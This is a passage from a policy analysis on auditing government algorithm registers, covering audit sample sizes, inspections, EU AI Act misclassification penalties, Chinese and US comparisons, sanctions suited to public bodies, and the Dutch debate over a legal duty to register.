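The same organisation writes both texts, so an office that doesn't know about a tool will leave it out of both. But different staff often write them for different purposes, which makes it less likely that both will omit the same system. Outside records also have gaps. According to the July letter, the Court of Audit found a backlog in registering the government's cloud applications, a list an auditor might otherwise have relied on.

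### How many entries to audit

An auditor asks the organisation for evidence behind an entry, such as the contract, the impact assessment, a sample decision letter and the log of overridden outputs. Auditors cannot check every entry, but a random sample can reveal a lot.

If 5% of the entries in the low tier are wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen entries are all right is 0.95ⁿ. For 59 entries this is 4.8%, so an auditor who checks 59 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong entry. If 1% of entries were wrong, an auditor would have only a 4.9% chance of finding no errors in 300, so an audit that finds none in 300 is good evidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

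These figures assume that the auditor recognises every wrong tier. If the auditor misses half of them, the sample has to be about twice as large:

| Share of entries that are wrong | Sample needed if the auditor recognises every error | Sample needed if the auditor recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

The number of entries an auditor must check depends little on the register's size unless the register is small. If 5% of entries are wrong, a random sample of 59 from a very large register gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The Dutch Algorithm Register listed 1,424 entries in the spring of 2026, and the same check there would take 58. For a single agency with 100 entries, it would take 45. One national audit is therefore much cheaper than separate audits of many small organisations.

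A sample of 59 entries is enough to show that a register contains errors, but too small to estimate the error rate precisely. If three of the 59 were wrong, the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 14%. With 15 wrong entries out of 300, the range narrows to between 3% and 8%. A government that wants to know whether its register is improving needs the larger sample.

Auditors should draw their sample from the low tier, because an error there can deprive people of safeguards, while an error in the high tier creates unnecessary work for an organisation. In the invented register of 570 entries from the first section, all 15 wrong labels were among the 555 low-tier entries, so an auditor who checked only high-tier entries would have found no errors.

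Factual fields let the auditor narrow the search further. Suppose 100 of those 555 entries describe systems that affect decisions about particular people, and all 15 errors are among them. An auditor who drew from all 555 would need about 100 entries for a 95% chance of finding an error, but one who drew only from the entries for those systems would need 17. Organisations would soon learn to describe their systems as not affecting such decisions, so the auditor should also draw some entries from the rest.

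The sample should also include withheld entries. Dutch bodies may leave some risk selection algorithms out of the register, or publish only part of an entry, if fraudsters could exploit the details. But they must be able to justify doing so, according to a letter published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. An auditor can ask for that justification without revealing the details to anyone else.

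A sample that measures errors well may still be a weak deterrent. Precision depends mainly on the number of entries sampled, while an organisation's chance of detection depends on the share of the register audited. An audit of 300 entries would cover about one in five entries in the Dutch register but only one in 12 of the 3,611 in the American inventory. Whether one in 12 is enough to deter misreporting depends on the ratio of compliance cost to penalty, *C*/*F*, in the earlier model.

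Sampling entries from the register cannot show how many systems are missing from it. For that, the auditor has to draw systems from an outside list and look for the matching entries. If 59 eligible systems drawn from contract records are all registered, the register probably covers at least 95% of the eligible systems in those records. Most software contracts involve no eligible system, so the auditor has to read many more than 59 contracts. If one in ten involves an eligible system, finding 59 systems means reading about 590 contracts. To check for systems that an agency built itself, the auditor needs another list, such as a record of the agency's servers or staff projects.

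### Inspecting the system

Inspection is the most expensive check because the inspector has to watch staff use the system, read its logs, and compare its outputs with the decisions that followed. It is the right check when the facts in an entry are correct but incomplete.

Since 2022, the Dutch benefits agency has used an algorithm called *Persoonlijk begeleiden* ("personal guidance") to find parents who may have to repay a large amount of childcare benefit and offer them help. More than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024. A register entry that accurately described this purpose would probably look harmless. But in May 2025 the Court of Audit warned that the agency could use what parents shared for fraud detection, because staff who looked for abuse could read the advisers' notes. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), a news agency report based on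 the newspaper *de Volkskrant*, reports that the algorithm was still in use and unregistered in December 2026.

An audit of register entries could not have found this system, and reading its description would not have revealed the main concern. The Court of Audit found the problem by examining the agency. The agency did not register the system in the year and a half after that finding, although it may still meet the government's end-of-December deadline for risk selection algorithms.

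If an authority can carry out only a few inspections a year, good candidates include exempted systems whose outputs staff almost never change, systems that several people have complained about, and tools that one agency rates as low-risk and another as high-risk.

### Powers under the AI Act

The AI Act has a procedure for systems that providers have wrongly declared not to be high-risk. Under Article 80, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, it works as follows:

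1. A market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, has "sufficient reason" to think that an exempted system is high-risk. It evaluates the system against the Article 6(3) conditions and the Commission's guidelines.
2. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply within a set period. The provider has to correct the system everywhere in the EU.
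3. If the provider misses the deadline, it faces fines, and the authority can restrict the system or take it off the market.
4. If the provider misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements, it faces fines even if it then complies.

Authorities may also carry out "appropriate checks" that take the EU database into account, which seems to leave room for random audits.

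The third step resembles the FDA's letters to sponsors. A provider that makes an honest mistake and corrects it in time pays no fine under Article 80, which is fair but leaves little reason to classify carefully before an authority asks. Only the fourth step punishes a provider for misclassifying a system to avoid the requirements, and the authority has to prove that motive. The provider's written assessment will usually give a respectable reason for the exemption. Internal emails might show a different one, but an authority rarely sees them.

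Under Article 99, a provider that breaks its main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small or medium-sized firm, the cap is whichever is lower. A firm with a turnover of €5 million would therefore risk at most €150,000. This is less than the €200,000 compliance cost in the earlier example, so misreporting would cost the firm less than complying even if it were certain to be caught. Small firms may also have lower compliance costs, but those costs may not fall with turnover as the cap does.

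The fines fit register entries poorly in two other ways. First, the list of duties behind the €15 million fine omits Article 6, which requires providers to register exempted systems, so the penalty for skipping that registration may depend on national law. Second, the fine for false information, up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, covers replies to an authority's request, and a false statement in the database may not count as one. An authority can avoid this second problem by asking the provider in writing to confirm the facts in its entry, since a false confirmation would clearly be covered. Sending a standard letter to a random sample of providers would cost very little.

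Members of the public have too few ways to raise concerns. Anyone can complain to an authority about a breach of the Act, but people affected by a decision can ask how AI contributed to it only if the system is high-risk. If a provider wrongly exempts a system, those people lose the right to an explanation that might have given them grounds for a complaint.

Each member state decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined. When a public body buys a system from a company, the company is normally the provider, so an authority can fine the company for wrongly exempting the system even in a country that doesn't fine public bodies. When a public body builds the system itself, it is the provider, and a country that doesn't fine public bodies has to rely on warnings and restrictions. The Act lets the European Data Protection Supervisor fine EU institutions up to €750,000 for most breaches.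 The fines go into the EU's general budget and must not affect the institution's effective operation.

States have to report each year on the fines they issue, but not on how many classifications they checked. If a country reports no fines, its providers might be following the rules, or it might not be inspecting them.

### China and the United States

In China, a regulator decides whether to accept an algorithm's registration. The Provisions on the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendation in Internet Information Services, which took effect in March 2022, apply to online services in mainland China that use algorithmic recommendation, such as personalised feeds and search rankings. Only providers whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise the public must file their algorithms. As issued, the rules give these providers ten working days after launch to submit their details,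 the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and a text for publication. The national internet regulator or its provincial office then has 30 working days to accept a complete filing and publish it with a number, or to refuse and explain why. If a provider files false material or conceals facts, the regulator can revoke the filing and issue a warning. In serious cases it can also order the service to stop updating its information and fine the provider between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (roughly 1,400 to 14,000 dollars).

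The fine would mean little to a large platform, but losing the filing could matter a great deal because the provider needs it to operate lawfully. This supports using penalties that restrict use. The Chinese rules are a weaker guide to checking tiers, because acceptance depends on whether the filing is complete, and outsiders cannot judge how well officials examine the self-assessment reports, which are not public. The rules also regulate companies, whereas the registers in this comparison mostly list the government's own systems.

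GAO's *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025) counted 94 AI requirements with government-wide reach, but US federal agencies face no fines for breaking them. Agencies must stop high-impact uses that lack safeguards, but each agency decides which of its own uses are high-impact. GAO can only recommend changes. In December 2023 it made 35 recommendations on AI requirements to 19 agencies, and by July 2025 three agencies had carried out four of them. Some of the others may have become obsolete when the administration replaced the underlying rules, but the slow progress suggests that an auditor's criticism alone does not get many errors fixed.

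### Sanctions that suit public bodies

Fining a public agency mostly moves money between public budgets, so a register needs penalties that affect the work of the agency's managers. These should start mild and become stronger if the agency does not respond.

A public list of overdue entries would show which of each organisation's entries are late and by how many days, and software could update it every night. In medicine, British and American universities improved their reporting of clinical trial results after campaigners named the sponsors with missing results, although other pressures were also at work. The Dutch government already publishes central government's progress with the register in an annual report, but a yearly total does not embarrass the office responsible for a particular system. The list needs due dates, so an entry would have to be created when an agency signs a contract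 or starts development. The list would not identify systems registered in the wrong risk tier.

One sanction would bar an agency from using a system, and its finance department from paying the supplier's first invoice, until the system's register entry had passed the software checks and the staff review. The medical journals' rule worked in a similar way, because researchers had to register their trials to get published. Ganguli notes in *A Question of Quality* that universities showed the most dramatic surge in registrations before the journals' 2005 deadline. Universities later lagged behind companies in posting results, when nothing they wanted depended on it. Withholding payment would also give suppliers a reason to hand over the facts that agencies need. The contract would have to include the condition from the start, or the agency could be in breach for not paying.

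Officials might file anything to release the payment, as some drug companies did when they entered "investigational drug". An entry must therefore be more than complete to count as valid. Emergencies also need an exception, such as a short provisional entry that expires after 60 days.

If an audit finds a false fact or an indefensible tier, the authority would send the organisation a letter giving it 30 days to correct the entry, with suspension to follow if it doesn't. More than 90% of the sponsors that received an FDA pre-notice complied, so such letters probably work for organisations that are merely disorganised. To encourage organisations to get entries right the first time instead of waiting for a letter, the authority could audit all of an organisation's low-tier entries in the year after finding a serious error.

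Suspending a system should stop officials from using its output while the service continues. If a benefits agency loses its fraud score for three months, caseworkers can select files for review at random or by published rules, and claimants still receive their money. Where removing a system would harm the public, as with some medical or safety tools, the authority could appoint an outside supervisor instead. There is no direct trial evidence on suspension because the FDA has rarely gone beyond letters, but Acceleron's quick response to a formal notice is encouraging.

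The best evidence on who should carry out the audits is the Gujarat experiment, in which auditors reported far more honestly when the factories no longer chose and paid them. The authority should therefore assign auditors to agencies at random and pay them from a common fund.

The penalty should also depend on the kind of error:

| What the audit finds | Response |
|---|---|
| Correct facts, but a tier that reasonable assessors could dispute | Correction and clearer guidance, with no penalty |
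| Correct facts, but a tier that clearly breaks the rule | 30 days to correct it, then suspension |
| A wrong fact that the organisation corrects before anyone asks | A dated correction in the entry, with no penalty |
| A wrong fact that an auditor finds | A public finding and an audit of the organisation's other low-tier entries |
| A system with no entry | Immediate listing as overdue, then suspension |

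The fourth row applies equally to careless and deliberate errors, because having to prove a motive would slow every case. If there is evidence of deception, ordinary disciplinary rules should apply to the official responsible.

### The Dutch case against a legal duty

All of these sanctions require a duty to register, which Dutch public bodies did not have when parliament asked the government to consider one. The Interior Ministry replied on 9 September 2025 that a legal duty was "not (yet)" appropriate and proposed an alternative (Ministerie van BZK, 2025).

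The ministry wants to turn the Algorithm Framework, the government's guide to the rules for algorithms, into a set of norms that an auditor can test. An independent IT auditor would then issue a statement on how far an organisation meets the norms. The organisation's leadership would answer for that statement to elected representatives, such as a municipal council, in what the ministry calls horizontal oversight. This oversight would inform the central regulators, in particular the data protection authority.

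The plan has much in its favor. The register grew by about half in the eight months before the letter, although registration was not mandatory. Norms and audits address confusion about the rules and ignorance of what an office has bought, which a law alone would not fix. Elected councils can ask whether a system should exist at all, a question that a regulator checking tiers would not raise. In a related argument about clinical trials, the FDA officials writing with Califf and colleagues worry that too much attention to enforcement distracts institutions from building their own reporting systems. They cite evidence that an experienced central office in each institution was key to compliance.

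A legal duty alone can also fail to fill a register. The Dutch cybersecurity act has required organisations to register since 15 August 2026. *Helft NIS2-organisaties mist deadline* (Monterie, 2026) reports that more than half of the organisations it covers had not done so a few days later, though many may have registered since.

The same example also shows the main advantage of a duty, which is that outsiders can measure compliance. Journalists could calculate that share because the law specified who had to register and by when. Without a duty, no entry is late, so nobody can list overdue entries or calculate a compliance rate. Much of the public pressure that followed the counts of missing trial results therefore also depended on a legal deadline.

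The October 2026 audits also suggest that the alternative is far from ready. The internal audit service examined the Algorithm Framework in eight central government organisations, including the tax administration and the employee insurance agency. Six had known little about it beforehand, and staff found it too complex. Only three could largely demonstrate that their algorithm complied with EU privacy law. Gemeente.nu describes the framework as existing mainly on paper. Norms that staff do not know cannot yet support an audit statement, although the auditors propose a decision tree showing which requirements apply to which algorithm, which might help.

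Councils would also depend on what the auditor reports to them. Councillors would learn little about an unlisted product in the benefits department from a statement that an organisation largely meets the norms. The letter does not specify who would choose and pay the auditors, and the Gujarat evidence suggests that this could determine whether their statements are reliable.

The two approaches are compatible. A short law could require public bodies to register every system that affects decisions about people, with a fixed list of facts and dates, and leave the quality of the system to norms, auditors and councils. The ministry has not ruled this out, and its position on lobbying suggests it accepts the principle. In November 2026 the interior minister wrote that an effective register of lobbyists has a basis in law (Boonstra, 2026, *Lobbyregister is ‘een belangrijke stap voorwaarts’*). According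 to a December 2025 letter from State Secretary van Marum, the government had also promised to decide by the end of 2026 whether to make human rights impact assessments more binding for certain algorithms.

From December 2027, the AI Act will require public authorities to register their use of high-risk AI. This requirement will not cover the many Dutch algorithms that affect people but are not high-risk AI, including all 84 that the tax administration called impactful. Registering those will remain voluntary unless the Netherlands passes a law requiring it.

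### Cost and capacity

The checks themselves need not be expensive. Suppose an authority responsible for 1,424 entries spends an hour reviewing each one, a day on each of 300 audits, and 15 days on each of 20 inspections. At 1,600 working hours or 200 working days a year, that comes to about four full-time staff. At €120,000 each, they would cost under €500,000 a year. These are rough assumptions, and follow-up could easily double the cost, because organisations dispute findings and auditors have to read contracts. After the first year, reviewers would only have to read new and changed entries.

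The regulator would still have to fund these checks. The Dutch data protection authority will receive €56.8 million in 2027, €3.1 million less than in 2026 (Monterie, 2026, *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht*). The checks would cost less than 1% of that budget, but a regulator that is cutting staff may well cut routine audits first, since they attract no publicity. A law giving the register its own funding would protect them.

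Inspectors are harder to find than funding. To judge whether caseworkers really review a score, an inspector needs to understand both the software and the benefits law. The AI Act will add to the demand. *AP waarschuwt* (Monterie, 2026) reports that, from December 2027, certain organisations must carry out a fundamental rights test before they use high-risk AI, and that the data protection authority is already telling them to prepare. Authorities that sample entries in 2027 could train inspectors before the high-risk rules apply, and would have a baseline for later error rates.

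One Dutch ministry told the Tweede Kamer in 2025 that registration takes staff and knowledge that are scarce in many agencies and also needed to modernise their computer systems. The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, similarly observes that smaller organisations lag behind more often because they have little capacity to manage the technology as well as use it. Sanctions that made no allowance for this would fall mainly on small municipalities. A central team could write one entry for each widely used product, with the supplier's help, and each municipality could add its own dates, numbers and legal basis.

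### Penalties and voluntary registration

Penalties could also shrink a voluntary register. Suppose that audits find an error in one in ten entries from honest but overworked offices, and that each finding costs the office €50,000 in staff time and lost use of the system. Publishing an entry would then cost these offices €5,000 on average, which they could avoid by staying out of the register. Careful offices would notice this first, so the register would lose some of its best entries.

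A government should therefore introduce checks before penalties. While registration is voluntary, an authority can run software checks, return vague entries and audit a sample to measure the error rate, but it should not penalise anyone for a mistake. Once registration is mandatory, omitting a system has to carry a heavier penalty than listing it wrongly. Otherwise an office that is unsure of a system's tier will do better to leave it out.

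A transition period in the first year would let organisations that already know of errors correct any entry or add any system without consequences, as long as the register kept the old version. Similarly, the AI Act requires authorities to consider how an infringement came to light, including whether the provider reported it, when they set a fine.

Some organisations would still leave out their most sensitive systems and hope that nobody checks. Sampling contracts and payments is the only check in the table that would find these systems, and it takes more work per system found than any audit of entries. An authority that can do only one kind of sampling should probably start with contracts and payments if most of its public bodies have registered little, and with low-tier entries if coverage is already good.
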